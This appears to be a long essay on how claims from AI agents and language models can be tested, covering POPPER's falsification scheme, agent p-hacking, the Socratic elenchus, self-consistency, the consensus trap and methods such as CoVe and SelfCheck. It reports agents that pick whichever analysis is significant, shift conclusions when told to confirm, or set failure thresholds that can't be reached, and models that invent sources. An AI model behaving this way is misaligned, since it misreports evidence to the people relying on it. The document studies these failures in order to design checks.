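Popper wanted researchers to try to refute their own claims, but POPPER looks for evidence against the opposite of the claim and calls the claim validated when it finds enough. No test result counts as a refutation of the claim itself. For example, if LCP2 regulates IL-2, one might expect it to have some physical contact with the IL-2 pathway. A test found none, but this only halved the evidence total, and a later test more than reversed the drop.

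If the total never reaches the threshold, POPPER's instructions require the summary to label the hypothesis "False". This is a mistake too, because the hypothesis may be true even if the system hasn't found enough evidence for it. With a power of 63.8%, the system would label more than a third of true hypotheses false.

A follower of Deborah Mayo could fairly say that a claim that passes POPPER has survived a reasonably severe test, whatever the procedure is called. If its assumptions hold, a claim has at most a 10% chance of passing when the relation it describes doesn't exist. But the test is severe only against the possibility of no relation at all, so GRAP2 and IL-2 may simply both be active wherever there are many immune cells. Karl Popper would have said only that such a claim was corroborated, and he would probably have asked for a riskier prediction.

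For example, the fifty-city claim predicts that heavy planters will have a heat-death rate at least 10% below the rest. Suppose the best estimate is 4% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 6%. This result would reject the null hypothesis of no difference, but it would also count strongly against the claim, because the whole interval is well below 10%. A system that tested only the null hypothesis would report a success. POPPER could avoid this by having the design agent state the smallest effect the claim predicts, and then testing whether the data rule out an effect that large.

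### Most validated claims can still be false

Even when POPPER's Type I error rate is very close to the 10% target, most of the hypotheses it validates can be false. Suppose it tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with the error rate and power it had on DiscoveryBench. It would validate about 64 of the true hypotheses and 10.3% of the 900 false ones, which is about 93. So about 59% of the validated hypotheses would be false.

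| True hypotheses, out of 1,000 | True ones validated | False ones validated | Share of validated hypotheses that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 319 | 52 | 86% |
| 100 | 64 | 93 | 41% |
| 10 | 6 | 102 | 6% |

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that if every hypothesis given to POPPER were false, everything it validated would be false too, and they warn against treating validated hypotheses as true discoveries to act on. The warning matters more when language models also write the hypotheses, because a model can generate thousands of them and may have no good way to identify the plausible ones.

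They suggest two remedies but haven't tested either. One is to divide α by the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses and α = 0.1, each total would have to reach 10,000, which keeps the chance of any false validation below 10%. But many true hypotheses would fall short, since a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0000000025 to reach that total.

The other remedy limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of validated hypotheses that are false. The system ranks the hypotheses by their totals and finds the longest list on which every total is at least 1,000 / (α × the length of the list). With α = 0.1, a list of 100 hypotheses would need totals of at least 100 each, while a list of one would need a total of at least 10,000. If the e-values are valid, on average no more than 10% of the hypotheses on the list are false, and nobody needs to know beforehand how many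 of the 1,000 are true. This guarantee is probably the more useful one for a laboratory deciding which hypotheses deserve an expensive experiment.

### Two agents and one dataset

E-values remain valid when a system runs many tests, but not when it tries many analyses within one test and reports the best. If the null hypothesis is true and an agent reports the smallest p-value from five independent analyses, the average e-value is about 2 instead of 1, so the bets are no longer fair. Huang and colleagues found no sign of this kind of searching, known as p-hacking, in the 128 failures, but POPPER's execution agent chooses its statistical method after looking at the data.

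In Fa and Culjak's vitamin D experiment, two agents with opposite instructions drew opposite conclusions from the same health survey. The result gives some idea of how much an analyst's choices can matter, but the experiment was small, and Fa and Culjak call it a toy experiment.

The agents also had less freedom than that description suggests. GPT-5.2 wrote their instructions. The agent looking for a relation was told to use the survey's weights, which correct for sampling some groups more heavily than others, and to adjust for income, education, body weight, smoking and several other factors. The agent looking for no relation was told to ignore the weights in its main analysis and adjust for little more than age and sex. Its instructions also suggested that it might study only a subgroup, such as people with higher incomes. If an agent didn't get the result it was looking for, it was to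 try one more defensible analysis and report both. The experiment therefore shows that instructions can determine a conclusion, but not that an agent would search for a particular result without such instructions.

Larger experiments suggest that both can happen. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs analysed the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. They tried different kinds of analysis and often reached opposite conclusions.

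*Inference after coding agents* (2026) looked at the choices agents made when analysing employment data. For example, an agent could measure employment in four ways and could choose whether to allow for differences between chains of businesses. Agents chose a given option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. In one run, Claude explained that it hadn't led with its strongest result because picking the smallest of about 30 p-values would overstate the evidence. That is good practice, but Claude had apparently already looked at about 30 results, and someone who saw only the final analysis wouldn't know that.

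An agent can also change its conclusion while its estimates stay nearly the same. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), one agent concluded that the data supported a hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs under neutral instructions and in 18 of 20 when told to confirm it, though its estimates barely changed. Half of its conclusions under neutral instructions quoted a rule for judging the hypothesis that it had written beforehand, compared with 2 of 20 when it was told to confirm. A second agent given the same instruction to confirm found significant positive effects less often than under neutral instructions. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gives examples of agents that reported several analyses with no sign of a relation, found one that favoured it, and answered "Yes".

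Scientists usually guard against p-hacking with preregistration, which means publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data. This doesn't work well when the data already exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in research that uses a language model to make measurements. Anyone can run a released model as often as they like before registering a plan, so the paper proposes registering the plan for a model that hasn't come out yet. With an existing dataset, a developer could let the agent choose its method on one part of the data and calculate the p-value on a part it hasn't seen. The final test would use less data and so have less statistical power, but its p-value would be valid.

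### A duty to attempt refutation

Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first" standard. The agent that produces an analysis should also criticize it by proposing other explanations and running checks that the conclusion would fail if it came from a hidden common cause, a biased sample, a measurement error or an arbitrary choice. Journals would require a package that lets reviewers rerun the analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to attack the main claim. Readers should treat a result that an agent helped produce as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

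Fa and Culjak cite POPPER as evidence that automated refutation is already feasible, but they object that it only reanalyses existing databases. One of POPPER's false positives illustrates the objection. The design agent proposed testing whether genetic variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent looked only at variants that affect the activity of RAB39A, in a type of white blood cell that may not produce IL-2, and reported a highly significant p-value. Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments that could separate the competing explanations, and they expect automated laboratories to run them eventually. But a better check on the existing data would also have caught this mistake, because the execution agent didn't run the test that the design agent had proposed.

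A weakness of the standard is that an agent can make a true claim appear to fail by running a weak test, as the vitamin D experiment illustrates. Suppose the agent that found a relation had submitted its result to a journal, and a reviewer had used the other agent as a critic. The critic would report no relation, and an editor might well conclude that the claim had failed, even though the critic's estimate was too imprecise to rule out the effect it was supposed to refute.

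An agent can also easily run hundreds of tests, which makes it likely that some will miss a real effect. If each of 20 independent checks has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, there is a 99% chance that at least one will miss it. The actual chance would be lower for 20 checks on a single dataset, because they overlap. A critic who reports only the failed check is reporting selectively, like a researcher who reports only the analysis that worked.

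The standard would therefore work better if critics had to list every check they ran and state the smallest effect each could have detected. Someone other than the agent under review should also decide in advance what would count as a failure. When Fei and colleagues' agents set their own failure thresholds, they often chose ones that could not be reached.

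## Refutation by questioning and what consistency can show

POPPER and the vitamin D agents had data to analyse. A council that has no death records and can't wait until 2030 for the fifty-city figures can still question the model and look for contradictions among its answers. Scholars call Socrates' version of this method the elenchus, from a Greek word for refutation. Since the 1980s they have argued over whether it can show that any particular belief is false.

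### Laches on courage

In Plato's *Laches*, Socrates asks the general Laches what courage is. Laches answers that a courageous man stays at his post and doesn't run away. Socrates points out that Scythian horsemen fight while retreating, and that people can also be courageous at sea, in illness or in poverty. He wants to know what all these people share. Laches suggests "a certain endurance of the soul" (English translation, Perseus Digital Library).

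Socrates then gets Laches to agree that courage is noble and that foolish endurance is harmful, and so not noble. But if all endurance is courage, foolish endurance would have to be both noble and not noble. Laches gives up the definition at once.

The argument is valid. Since some endurance is foolish, these three claims can't all be true:

- All endurance of the soul is courage.
- Courage is always noble.
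- Foolish endurance is not noble.

Laches could have kept his definition by giving up either of the other claims, and his later answers suggest he should have considered this. Socrates asks him to compare two soldiers. One holds his ground because he has worked out that help is coming and that the enemy is weaker. The other holds his ground in the opposing army, with none of these advantages. Laches thinks the second man is braver, although his endurance is more foolish. He also thinks that people who dive into wells without any skill are braver than expert divers. If he is right, and courage is always noble, then foolish endurance can be noble. But neither he nor Socrates reconsiders the earlier claim that foolish endurance can't be noble.

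Laches faces Duhem's problem too, but without an experiment. He can be certain that he has made a mistake somewhere, because a contradiction doesn't depend on an instrument that might be faulty, but he has no new observation to help him find it.

How much less confident he should be in the definition depends on how sure he was of the other claims. Suppose he was 90% sure of each of the three and treated them as independent. By the arithmetic used earlier for Duhem's problem, the contradiction should lower his confidence in each to about 63%. If he was only 50% sure of the definition and 90% sure of each of the others, his confidence in the definition should fall to about 16%, and in each of the others to about 83%. The elenchus can therefore count heavily against one belief, but only if the person had better reasons for the rest.

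### Vlastos and Benson

Gregory Vlastos started the modern debate with *The Socratic Elenchus* (1983). According to *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020), a review of the literature that followed, Vlastos noticed that Socrates claims more than his arguments prove. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates asks whether he hasn't proved that what he said is true. But he has only ever shown that his opponent's thesis conflicts with other claims the opponent accepted without argument.

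Vlastos's answer was that Socrates relied on two assumptions, from which a third claim follows:

- Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.
- So all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true.

The conclusion seems to follow because, if Socrates had a false moral belief, he would also have true beliefs that entailed its negation. His beliefs would then be inconsistent, which the second assumption rules out. The premises he uses against other people are among his own beliefs, so they are true as well, and whatever contradicts them is false. If Laches had kept his definition by deciding that foolish endurance can be noble, Socrates could have found other beliefs Laches held that contradicted the definition.

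Vlastos thought Socrates had learned from experience that people with false moral beliefs always contradict themselves in the end. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith replied that experience couldn't have taught him this, because his conversations showed him only that people's beliefs were inconsistent, not which of them were true. They also found a gap in the derivation. The true beliefs that contradict a false moral belief needn't be moral ones, so Socrates' moral beliefs could be consistent with each other and still include a false one.

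Richard Kraut doubted that there was a problem to solve, because every argument has premises that nobody has argued for, and people still prove things. He also thought it would be arrogant of Socrates to assume that he could always find another argument, however many premises his opponent withdrew. Vlastos conceded that only the *Gorgias* contains evidence for the assumption about false moral beliefs. He now thought that in earlier dialogues Socrates picks premises so reasonable that his opponents won't give them up to save their thesis.

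*Socratic Method* (Benson, 2009) interprets the elenchus as a test of whether people have the knowledge they claim, since a person who knew what courage was would have consistent beliefs about it. Socrates requires only that the other person believes the premises and recognises that he believes them. But the person also believes the thesis, so if the two conflict, the method gives no reason to reject the thesis rather than a premise. By Benson's count, Socrates examines the supposed wisdom of 21 people in these dialogues. None turns out to be wise, and only seven come to accept that they are ignorant.

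Scholars may never agree about what Socrates intended, but they disagree less about the logic, which is the useful part of the debate for someone questioning a language model. Benson accepts that an argument of this form could show a thesis false if its premises were more credible than the thesis. If a model gives two contradictory answers, it has made a mistake and isn't a reliable source on that question. To find out which answer is false, the questioner needs some other reason to trust one of them.

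Removing a contradiction can make matters worse when there is no reason to reject one claim rather than the other. Davidson points out in *Plato's Philosopher* that making our beliefs consistent may as easily reduce our knowledge as increase it, because we don't know which of them are false. A model that has given one true answer and one false one can become consistent by withdrawing the true one.

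### The same assumption about a language model

Socrates usually insists that people answer with their real opinions. A model's answer can change with the wording of the question, so a questioner has to find out which answers are stable before looking for contradictions. Applied to models, Vlastos's assumption would be that whenever a model gives a false answer, further questions can draw out true answers that entail its negation. This is unlikely to hold for every kind of claim.

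| False answer | Would the model's other answers expose it? |
|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 418 | Probably, because there are other ways to do the sum |
| A wrong birth date for a famous person | Often, because it may clash with other dates in the person's life |
| A mistake that most websites repeat | Less often, because related answers may contain the same mistake |
| An invented study | Rarely, because no text about the study exists |
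| A wrong figure for heat deaths in 2028 | No, because nobody has counted them yet |

Questioning works best on the multiplication error. A model that answers 418 for 17 × 24 will probably also answer that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that these add up to 408, which contradicts its first answer. Questioning is much less likely to expose the invented study. If the model makes up a journal and a sample size to go with it, these details may fit together perfectly, since there are no facts for them to contradict.

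Vlastos's assumption was about moral claims. A model's training text contains arguments for many incompatible moral positions, so a persistent questioner could probably get the model to contradict almost any moral claim it makes, including true ones. This makes the assumption easy to satisfy but not very useful for identifying false claims.

Even for arithmetic, the assumption wouldn't tell a questioner which answer to give up. It implies that false answers come with true ones that contradict them, but true answers may also be contradicted by false ones. Vlastos's Socrates avoids this difficulty because his own beliefs are supposed to be consistent. Language models often give different dates when someone rewords a question, so there is no comparable argument that all the answers they give reliably are true.

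### Agreeing witnesses

The council will want to know whether it counts in a claim's favour when questioning turns up no contradiction. Coherentist philosophers hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two old objections. The first is that coherence is only a relation among beliefs, so it is hard to see how anyone could learn from it about the world outside them. The second is that incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent. Both objections apply when a language model writes a consistent history of a city that doesn't exist, then writes an equally consistent one that contradicts it.

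Most coherentists answer by giving special weight to beliefs close to experience, such as reports of observations. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis compared such reports to "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each witness deserves little trust, but their agreement can make the story very probable, because lying or confused witnesses are unlikely to tell the same false story by chance.

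How strongly agreement between two sources supports a claim depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose a yes/no claim has a 50% prior probability, and two independent sources, each right 70% of the time, both answer "yes". If the claim is true, the probability that both answer "yes" is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If it is false, both must be wrong, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

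| Sources | Both answer "yes" if the claim is true | Both answer "yes" if it is false | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| The second copies the first half the time | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.75 |
| The second always copies the first | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Independent, each right 50% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

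A source that always copies adds nothing to the original 70%. Sources that are right only half the time add nothing either, however many of them agree, because they are as likely to support the claim when it is false as when it is true.

The last row settles a dispute between Lewis and the philosopher Laurence BonJour, at least when the dispute is stated in terms of probability. Lewis thought each witness needed some credibility of his own, and BonJour replied that independence was enough. Michael Huemer and later Erik Olsson, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, proved that Lewis was right. If a single report doesn't change the probability of a claim, two such reports that are independent in the table's sense don't change it either.

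In one of several attempts to defend BonJour, William Roche suggests that BonJour meant only witnesses whose word makes a claim 50% probable. That is a different condition, and a generous one when a question has many possible answers. Suppose a question has eleven possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, and each source independently is right half the time and otherwise picks at random among the ten wrong answers. Two sources that agree are then about 91% likely to be right. But a source that raises an answer's probability from 1 in 11 to 1 in 2 already has plenty of credibility in Lewis's sense.

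If two sources are each right 70% of the time and give the same answer, that answer has a 98% chance of being right when wrong sources rarely make the same mistake. If wrong sources always make the same mistake, as they must on a yes/no question, the chance is only 84%. This matters for language models because many sources can share a popular misconception.

### Why no coherence score can be relied on in every case

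Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) proved that no measure of coherence can always give the more coherent set of reports the higher probability of being true. Olsson (2005) proved a similar result in a different way. Both results hold even if the reports are independent, individually credible and equally reliable. A developer who ranks answers by how well their parts fit together therefore cannot assume that a higher-ranked answer is more likely to be true.

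Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses two sets of three claims whose ranking depends on how reliable the reports are. In a small example of the same kind, each story has a 20% prior chance of being entirely true, but the stories differ in how they can be false.

| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 20% | 20% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 60% |
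| All three false | 50% | 0% |
| Probability that the whole story is true, with good witnesses | 87% | 88% |
| The same, with poor witnesses | 48% | 44% |

Suppose stories A and B each consist of three claims, and each claim is reported by a different, independent witness. A good witness is ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a poor witness only twice as likely. Story B is slightly more probable if the witnesses are good, but story A is more probable if they are poor. A coherence score that depends only on the contents of the stories ranks them the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong about which story is more probable in at least one.

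Coherence can still be useful evidence. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, for almost all the established measures. But the proofs rule out a measure that works every time, so someone who scores a model's answers for coherence still needs to know how reliable the model is on that kind of question, and the answers don't contain that information.

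### Asking the same question again

The most common way to apply Lewis's idea is to ask one model the same question many times. Researchers call the agreement among the answers self-consistency, and the simplest method accepts the answer that appears most often.

Counting agreement is harder when answers are sentences, since "She was born in 1953" and "Her year of birth was 1953" use different words. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same. It then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups, using the formula

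H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all mean the same, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 1, and if all ten differ, it is about 3.3. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, varied the question instead. They asked models for the birth dates of 128 people, wording the request in 32 ways. For example, one version asked for the "day" rather than the "date", and another began with a lowercase letter. They set the models' randomness as low as possible, so the wording caused most or all of the differences between answers.

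GPT-4, the best model in the 2023 tests, gave the right date in 54.4% of its answers. When all 32 versions produced the same date, that date was right 90.8% of the time, so agreement was a useful but fallible sign of accuracy. Agreement was almost useless as a sign for Falcon-7B, a much weaker model, which gave a unanimous date for 20 people and was right about one of them.

Across the models, answers about famous people were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.72 between consistency and views of the person's Wikipedia page. The training text probably mentions these people's birth dates far more often. These models are now old, and current ones would surely get more of the dates right, but the experiment still shows that answers can be consistent without being accurate.

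### Mistakes that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the unanimous mistakes. They called an error self-consistent if a model's standard answer was wrong and 15 further answers all meant the same thing. They compared nine models from two families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

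Tan and colleagues then tested several methods of detecting errors. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to the words in its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
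| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| A small network trained to spot errors from the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 at detecting self-consistent errors across all four models and both sets of questions. This result is nearly true by definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if all the answers have the same meaning, so its entropy should be about 0. That is the lowest possible value, so no correct answer can look less suspicious by this measure.

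The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee that those methods will do worse. The trained network could still distinguish most repeated errors from right answers, so the model's internal state must contain some sign of the mistake that never appears in its answers. To detect that sign, a city council would need access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers, and it has neither.

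Asking a model the same question more times doesn't remove the errors it makes consistently. Imagine a model that always answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to 10, and varies its answers to the other 30. Keeping only the unanimous answers leaves 70, of which 60, or 86%, are right. Asking each question a thousand times instead of fifteen would still leave the same ten mistakes. The program picks the tokens afresh each time, but every answer comes from the same weights, so agreement among the answers is not independent confirmation.

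Checking an answer against a different model may work better than asking the same model again. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same error every time, Llama 3.1 70B also repeated that error on only 9.6%. But Llama is five times the size of Qwen and may simply know more of the answers, so the low figure is not strong evidence that the models' mistakes are independent.

### The consensus trap

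Repeated mistakes do more damage when developers train a model on its own majority answers, a method they use when they have many problems but no answer key. The model attempts each problem many times, the program treats the most common answer as correct, and training rewards every attempt that reached it.

Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer works better than one might expect, because many of the reward decisions can be correct even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose a model attempts a problem 64 times and never finds the right answer. If 20 attempts agree on one wrong answer and the other 44 give various others, training wrongly rewards the 20 but correctly gives the 44 no reward, so about 69% of the reward decisions are correct. But training also pushes the model towards the majority answer. Once all 64 attempts agree on it, every reward for that problem is wrong,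 and the error can no longer be detected from disagreement among the attempts.

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap. When they trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems in this way, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%. The accuracy of the majority answer was about 70% and didn't improve. Training on majority answers increases agreement whether or not those answers are right, so an increase in agreement during training isn't evidence that a model is getting better.

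Pan and colleagues' remedy also works without an answer key. The model learns to judge the reasoning behind its own answers, and training skips a problem if most of these judgements reject the majority answer. To teach the model to judge, the researchers label the majority answer correct and the least common answer incorrect. Some of these labels are wrong, but they were accurate enough to help. With this filter, the share of correct rewards stayed above 90%, and the share of majority answers that were right rose from 75% to 88%.

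An internal check can therefore catch some repeated mistakes. This is to be expected in mathematics, where a wrong answer often depends on a step that contradicts something else the model can work out. The check was less dependable on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that the researchers hadn't used for training. Two of their three models became much better at judging their answers to these questions, but the third model's accuracy fell from 56.9% to 55.2%. On one set of mathematics problems, its accuracy had risen from 57.0% to 77.2%. The models may have lacked the facts they needed to spot their mistakes, or the training may not have carried over to a new subject.

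## Questioning procedures written for language models

If a model makes the same mistake every time it answers a question, repeating the question won't expose the mistake, but asking a different one sometimes will. Since 2022, researchers have written procedures for choosing what to ask. In most of them, a program sends the model a series of prompts and collects the replies. The early procedures ran on models that developers have since replaced, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the way they arranged the questions is still relevant.

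### Asking for reasons and rating them

Chang (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method*, turned techniques such as definition and cross-examination into prompts. One result was CRIT, a template for judging the argument in a document. It works as follows:

1. The model finds the document's main claim and the reasons given for it.
2. For each reason, the model describes the evidence, then rates the strength of the argument and the credibility of its sources from 1 to 10. If the evidence is a claim from another document, the program runs CRIT on that document first.
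3. The model thinks of counterarguments and rates them in the same way.
4. The program multiplies each pair of ratings and averages the products to get a score for the document.

The procedure ends when no reason depends on a further document, and Chang sets no limit on how far back it can go.

Chang reports no benchmark score and no comparison with another method. The worked example is a textbook paragraph arguing for regulation of advertising aimed at children. GPT-3 rated the paragraph's three reasons 8 and 8, 9 and 9, and 9 and 9, for a total score of 75%. The paragraph cites no sources, so it's unclear what the credibility ratings measured.

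GPT-3 also rated a counterargument 6 and 6, but Chang judged it too weak and left it out of the total. The published formula includes counterarguments and would have given a score of about 66%. It adds their scores instead of subtracting them, so a counterargument rated 10 and 10 would have raised the document's score to about 82%.

### Breaking a question into smaller ones

*The Art of Socratic Questioning* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses questions to solve problems rather than to judge a finished argument. The model answers a question and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. If confidence is high, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise the model writes simpler sub-questions and answers each in the same way, which may produce further sub-questions. The program turns the answers into short statements called hints, and the model tries the original question again with these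 hints. The program limits the number of attempts (turns) and the levels of sub-questions (depth), so the model must eventually give an answer.

One physics problem asks why a heavy rock and a light rock fall with the same acceleration. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, ChatGPT answered that gravity exerts the same force on both. With sub-questions, it first wrote the formula for gravitational force, which implies a stronger pull on the heavy rock. It then chose the correct answer, that the ratio of force to mass is the same for both.

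ChatGPT averaged 50.7% with up to three turns on four sets of questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and logic, compared with 45.1% with chain-of-thought prompting and 46.0% with a majority vote among several chains of thought. Xu and colleagues report gains of about three to five percentage points on every set, but they pick the better of the two-turn and three-turn runs for each set. With three turns throughout, the gain in physics is less than one point.

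Despite its name, this procedure doesn't look for contradictions. It also depends on the model reporting uncertainty, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT was overconfident and so rarely generated sub-questions. When the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the program accepts it without further questioning.

### Choosing between contradictory answers

Maieutic prompting, named after the Greek word for midwifery, comes closer to the elenchus because it uses contradictions. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 answered "true" to both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero", and presents a procedure designed to work with a model this unreliable.

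The program takes a statement that is either true or false and prompts the model to explain why it is true and, separately, why it is false. It then asks the model whether each explanation is true and whether its negation is true. If the model answers yes to one and no to the other, the answer is stable and that branch is finished. Otherwise, the program asks for reasons for and against the explanation. It stops after two levels and discards any branch that never reaches a stable answer.

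The result is a tree of explanations that may contradict one another. To choose among them, the program gives each stable explanation a weight,

b = (p − q) / (p + q),

where p is the probability the model gives to "true" for the explanation and q is the probability it gives to "true" for the negation. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.05, b is 0.9. Each link between an explanation and the statement above it also has a weight. A standard solver then finds the combination of true and false that satisfies the greatest total weight.

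Jung and colleagues use the statement "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars" to illustrate an explanation. The weights below and the explanation about the spaceship are invented.

| Explanation or link | Weight |
|---|---|
| Kirk is a character in Star Trek | 0.9 |
| If so, he isn't part of Star Wars | 0.8 |
| Kirk commands a spaceship | 0.9 |
| If so, he is part of Star Wars | 0.6 |

If the statement is true, the second line fails and the other three add up to 2.4. If it is false, only the last line fails and the total is 2.6, so the program answers "false".

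This procedure supplies a rule for deciding which beliefs to give up, which Laches lacked. But the weights for the explanations come from the model, so the procedure will tend to keep a false claim that has high model confidence and reject true claims that have less.

On CREAK, a set of statements about people, places and things, GPT-3 scored 85.2% with maieutic prompting and 75.4% with the best other prompting method. On the commonsense questions of CSQA 2.0, the scores were 69.5% and 60.8%. Part of the gain came from a second, smaller model that judged which explanations supported or contradicted each other. On a third set, replacing that model's judgements with weights from GPT-3 reduced accuracy from 72.5% to 65.6%.

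Experts also reviewed 50 questions that the procedure got wrong. In 42% of them, every explanation the procedure had accepted was factual. Jung and colleagues found that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer, which may be why true explanations could support a wrong answer.

### Checking facts apart from the draft

A model often gets a fact right when asked about it directly, even if it has just got the same fact wrong in a longer answer. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) relies on this to check a draft answer in a single pass. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request for politicians born in New York. The draft answer includes Hillary Clinton. The model then writes questions to check the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and answers them. It answers that she was born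 in Chicago, so it leaves her out of the final list.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four ways of arranging these steps. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in its context. In the two-step version, it answers the questions from a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft. The factored version also gives each question its own prompt, so one answer can't influence another. "Factor and revise" adds a separate step in which the model compares each answer with the draft.

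The table shows how much of the output was correct when Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, did the tasks. The baseline is the same model answering without any checks.

| Version | People born in a given city | Harder lists, such as orchids of Vietnam | Facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 17% | 12% | 56% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 61% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 64% |
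| Factor and revise | not tested | not tested | 71% |

CoVe improves these percentages mostly by removing content. On the easier lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the drop in correct names relatively small, though it is more than a third. The results were better for the biographies, where the percentages imply about nine correct facts per biography with or without the checks, while unsupported facts fell from about seven to between three and four.

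The wording of the questions seems to matter too. On the harder lists, the factored version scored 22% when the model asked open questions and 19% when it asked yes/no questions. With only 55 lists, this difference could be due to chance. But Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not the claim was true.

### Working a step out again

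Mathematical reasoning needs a different kind of check, because an error may lie in the inference from one step to the next. When asked whether its solutions were correct, GPT-3.5 approved at least 98% of the wrong ones on two sets of problems. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) therefore has the model redo each step without seeing the original.

For every step in a solution, the program uses four separate prompts:

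1. The model states what the step is trying to achieve.
2. It picks out the earlier lines and facts that the step depends on.
3. It tries to achieve the same goal from those lines and facts alone.
4. It compares the new step with the original and reports whether they agree, conflict or have no clear relation.

In one example, a solution required rewriting 6x = x² + y² as the standard equation of a circle. The original step gave a radius of 3/2. When the model redid the step, it got the correct radius, 3.

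The program then gives the whole solution a score of

w = 2 / (1 + eᵃ),

where a is the number of conflicting steps plus 0.3 for each unclear one. A solution with no problems scores 1, one conflict reduces the score to 0.54, and two reduce it to 0.24. Steps that agree don't raise the score, because otherwise a long solution could make up for an error by including plenty of easy steps. When the model has produced several solutions, the program uses the scores as weights in a vote.

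On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice problems, SelfCheck's weighted voting raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 59.2% to 64.6%. The baseline was majority voting, which with only two solutions per problem means choosing at random when they disagree. Exactly one of the two solutions was right in 26.4% of the problems. The figures imply that SelfCheck chose the right one in about 70% of these cases, compared with 50% for random choice.

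When GPT-4 checked its own solutions to GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, its accuracy went from 87.1% to 86.9%. Accuracy rose to 88.1% when GPT-3.5 checked GPT-4's solutions instead. Miao and colleagues think this is because two different models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

In an earlier method by Weng and colleagues, a program hides a number in the problem and prompts the model to recover it by working backwards from the answer. For example, if Ann had 12 apples, gave some away and has 7 left, the hidden number must be 5. The method fails when the answer doesn't determine the hidden number.

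### Labels, confidence figures and sources

A user without a special program can apply the procedure in Vidotto, *The Socratic Stress Test (SST)*, an unreviewed preprint from the University of Padua. It has no date but cites a paper from September 2025. The user gets an ordinary answer and then types "SST". For each statement in the answer, the model has to give:

- a label, which is FACT if evidence supports the statement, HYP if it is a plausible hypothesis, and UNK if there isn't enough evidence
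- a confidence figure from 0 to 100
- one or two sources, by author and year
- one thing that remains unknown
- the outside check most worth making

A statement without a source drops one level, from FACT to HYP or from HYP to UNK. The test normally ends after one pass, though the user can repeat it until the labels stop changing.

The rule about sources penalises a model for admitting that it has none, but lets a statement keep its label if the model invents an author and a year. Vidotto knows that models invent sources. When a model suggested references for a paper, one was made up and another attached real authors to a source that didn't exist. Two more were real, but one didn't contain the claims attributed to it and the other covered a narrower subject. In another session, a model labelled a wrong page count FACT, admitted the mistake when challenged, and minutes later repeated the wrong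 number as FACT.

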